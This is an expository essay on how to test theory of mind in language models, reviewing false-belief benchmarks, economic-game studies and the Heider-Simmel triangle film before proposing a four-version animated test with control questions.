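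After language models passed false-belief tests, the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink their tests. Ullman rejects this choice because he thinks a test can be valid for people while a machine that passes it remains suspect. In his view, judging another mind includes considering how it probably produced its answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether the false-belief task has construct validity for language models.

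The scale rates words, so the same description should get the same score whether a person or a model wrote it. Doubts about whether that score reflects the same understanding in both could become an excuse for never giving a machine credit, but researchers can check whether it does. They could have human scorers rate a mix of descriptions by people and models without knowing which are which, then ask each describer what the triangles will do next. If people whose descriptions earned a 5 for intentionality predicted the next move correctly 85% of the time, and models with the same score did so 55% of the time, the score would be a poorer guide to understanding in models than in people. If the percentages were about equal, it would be hard to justify interpreting the score differently for models.

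### Saying and using

A model may describe a mental state correctly and then ignore it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to decide whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Their updated results include GPT-5, released in August 2025. Guessing would give 50% on each question:

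| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

Scores of 15% and 25% are lower than guessing would produce. These models seem to have judged Mary as if she knew what they had been told about the can, although they had correctly answered that she didn't. The Director Task produced the same kind of error with coloured blocks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that the great majority of benchmarks test only what it calls literal theory of mind, not whether a model acts on its answer.

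One reply is that the models have the ability but need a prompt to use it. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knew, its accuracy rose to 96.9% on predictions and 84.1% on judgments. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy on judgments only to 42.2%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) reports similarly mixed results for three smaller models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove that the model already had the knowledge, and that the remaining errors don't prove that it can't do better.

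Other results show models using predictions about an opponent in tasks that don't require them to describe anyone's thoughts. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) compared 2,099 runs of several models with 251 people in two economic games. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program tracks the player's habits and allows for what its own past choices have led the player to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own.

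The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated programs. The simplest did not account for the player's thinking, and the most sophisticated accounted for the player's reasoning about the program. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its scores rose as the programs got more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly.

These results are good evidence that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent's strategy, but the comparison with people was uneven. The AI models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and choose within three or four seconds. The opponents were also programs that followed rules, so a player could win by spotting a pattern without thinking about a mind. Sohail and colleagues addressed this by fitting models of different strategies to the players' choices. In the inspection game,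 GPT-5's choices best fit a strategy of anticipating how one's own moves will influence the opponent. Simulated players using that strategy earned about as much as GPT-5 but changed their choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5, so the fit was only partial.

Success at influencing beliefs also varies between models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), players had to plan and act to give someone else a belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people, while Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than people.

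GPT-5 outplays people at rock-paper-scissors but gets most of the judgments about Mary, a character in a story, wrong. Neither result can establish whether a model uses what it has written about the triangles, so the follow-up question has to be about the same clip.

### What a low score would show

A low score would not prove that a model lacks social inference either. The model may have lost track of the triangles, which is a serious possibility given how models perform on simpler tests of motion. It may have understood the coaxing but written only "the red triangle moves towards the blue one several times". It may also have avoided attributing thoughts to the triangles because triangles do not think.

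Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite Heider and Simmel's film as evidence that people readily attribute intentions to things on minimal cues. A model that doesn't do this gets a low intentionality score, even though it is right that the triangles have no intentions. According to *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to non-human things, including animals and spirits, without harming their performance on theory-of-mind tests. This effect may extend to cartoon triangles, but that is a guess.

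A tester can remove a model's grounds for refusing by asking what story the animator wanted to tell. This wording invites the model to mention mental states, so the tester should use it for the random clips too. If the model's score then rises for the coaxing clip but stays low for the random ones, it probably understood the coaxing earlier but described it literally. If the score rises equally for both, the model is just responding to the wording. If the model confidently describes the wrong story, neither reluctance nor literal phrasing can explain the error.

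Poor vision is harder to rule out. Gao and colleagues argue that it can't explain their results for the doll's view, because a model that couldn't make out the pictures should score near chance, and the models they tested scored well below it. They conclude that the models are "egocentric but not blind". But a bias in matching pictures could also push scores below chance. A model that picks the view most like the picture it was given will be consistently wrong, whether or not it has computed what the doll sees.

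A low score is good evidence of a gap in social inference if the model can report where each shape went, agrees to tell a story about the shapes, and correctly explains coaxing in a written example, but still misreads the film. Researchers can also give the model the shapes' positions as numbers. If it then gets the story right, the difficulty was in seeing the film.

### One clip in four versions

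A test that meets these objections needs newly generated clips, control clips with matching movements, small edits that reverse the right answer, and follow-up questions that require a prediction or an action. People also have to take the test in the same format as the models. The following clip is an invented example.

The film shows a room from above. Two closed boxes stand along the top, three units to the left and right of the middle. A small blue triangle puts a yellow disc in the left box, goes down the side of the room and stops at the bottom middle, eight units below the line of the boxes, with a wall in front of it. A large red triangle then takes the disc out of the left box, carries it straight across to the right box and leaves. The film stops before the blue triangle moves again. The boxes look the same from outside, so the last frame doesn't show where the disc is.

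Viewers learn beforehand that triangles can't see through walls. If the wall is *d* units in front of the blue triangle, its lines of sight to the two boxes pass the wall 3*d*/8 units to the left and right of the middle. A centred wall therefore hides both boxes, and everything between them, if its length is at least 0.75 × *d*. If the wall is shorter, the blue triangle sees the disc leave one box and enter the other. Changing the wall's length or distance can thus reverse the right answer:

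| Version | Wall length | Distance (*d*) | Length needed to hide the move | Does blue see the move? | Box blue tries first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | No | Left |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes | Right |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | No | Left |
| D | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | Yes | Right |

The triangles move identically in all four versions, so a viewer can't work out the answer from their speed, rotation, contact or distance from each other. A viewer who always chooses the box that contains the disc gets only B and D right, and one who has learned from false-belief stories that characters return to the old place gets only A and C right. The rule "a long wall means left" works only for A and B. No rule based only on the wall's length, or only on its distance, works for all four.

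The tester would give credit for a set only if the viewer gets all four clips right. A viewer who guesses would do this about 6% of the time (1 in 16). A viewer who keeps track of what the blue triangle saw, but slips on 10% of clips, would do it about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), roughly ten times as often. The tester would repeat the test in many new rooms, with left and right swapped in half of them.

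Viewers first describe the film freely and then answer four questions, each in a separate session so that one answer can't prompt the next:

- Which box is the disc in now?
- Would light from a lamp in the blue triangle's place reach the boxes?
- Which box will the blue triangle try first if it wants the disc?
- Should the right-hand box flash before the blue triangle sets off?

The lamp question is a physical control because it requires the same geometry but no reasoning about a mind. In the last question, the viewer chooses whether to trigger a flash, which draws the blue triangle to the right-hand box and loses the viewer one point. The viewer earns three points if the blue triangle goes straight to the disc. Flashing earns 3 − 1 = 2 points in versions A to D, while doing nothing earns 0 in A and C and 3 in B and D. The viewer should therefore flash only when the blue triangle is mistaken,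 though the instructions contain nothing about what it knows.

Some people watch the film. If the models receive still frames, other people receive the same frames. Everyone gets the same instructions and chance to look again. The tester drops any room that most people who watched the film got wrong. She also asks the questions about a blank film and about one in which the red triangle never opens a box.

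The answers help locate a failure:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong about where the disc is | The model did not follow the film |
| Right about the disc, wrong about the lamp | It could not work out the lines of sight |
| Right about both, but always chooses the same box for blue | It ignored what blue had seen |
| Right about blue's choice, wrong about the flash | It did not use its prediction when acting |
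| All answers right, but no thoughts in the description | It prefers literal descriptions |

Many people would probably describe version A as a trick. The program gave the red triangle no aim except to move the disc, so the scorer shouldn't treat "trick" as the correct answer. But if people use words like "trick" more often for A than for B, and a model does the same, then the model's descriptions, like people's, depend on what the blue triangle could see.

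A program could pass with the single rule that an agent returns to where it last saw the disc. It would have to record what the blue triangle saw separately from what actually happened, which is already a simple form of belief attribution. The rule would not help with coaxing, and testing for that needs a different edit to the animation. The blue triangle could push at the door and fail to open it in one version, and look outside and back away in another. The red triangle would then open the door and nudge the blue one towards it, with the same movements in both. A viewer who understands the difference should call the nudges help in the first version and persuasion in the second, and should expect the blue triangle to turn back only in the second if the red one leaves.
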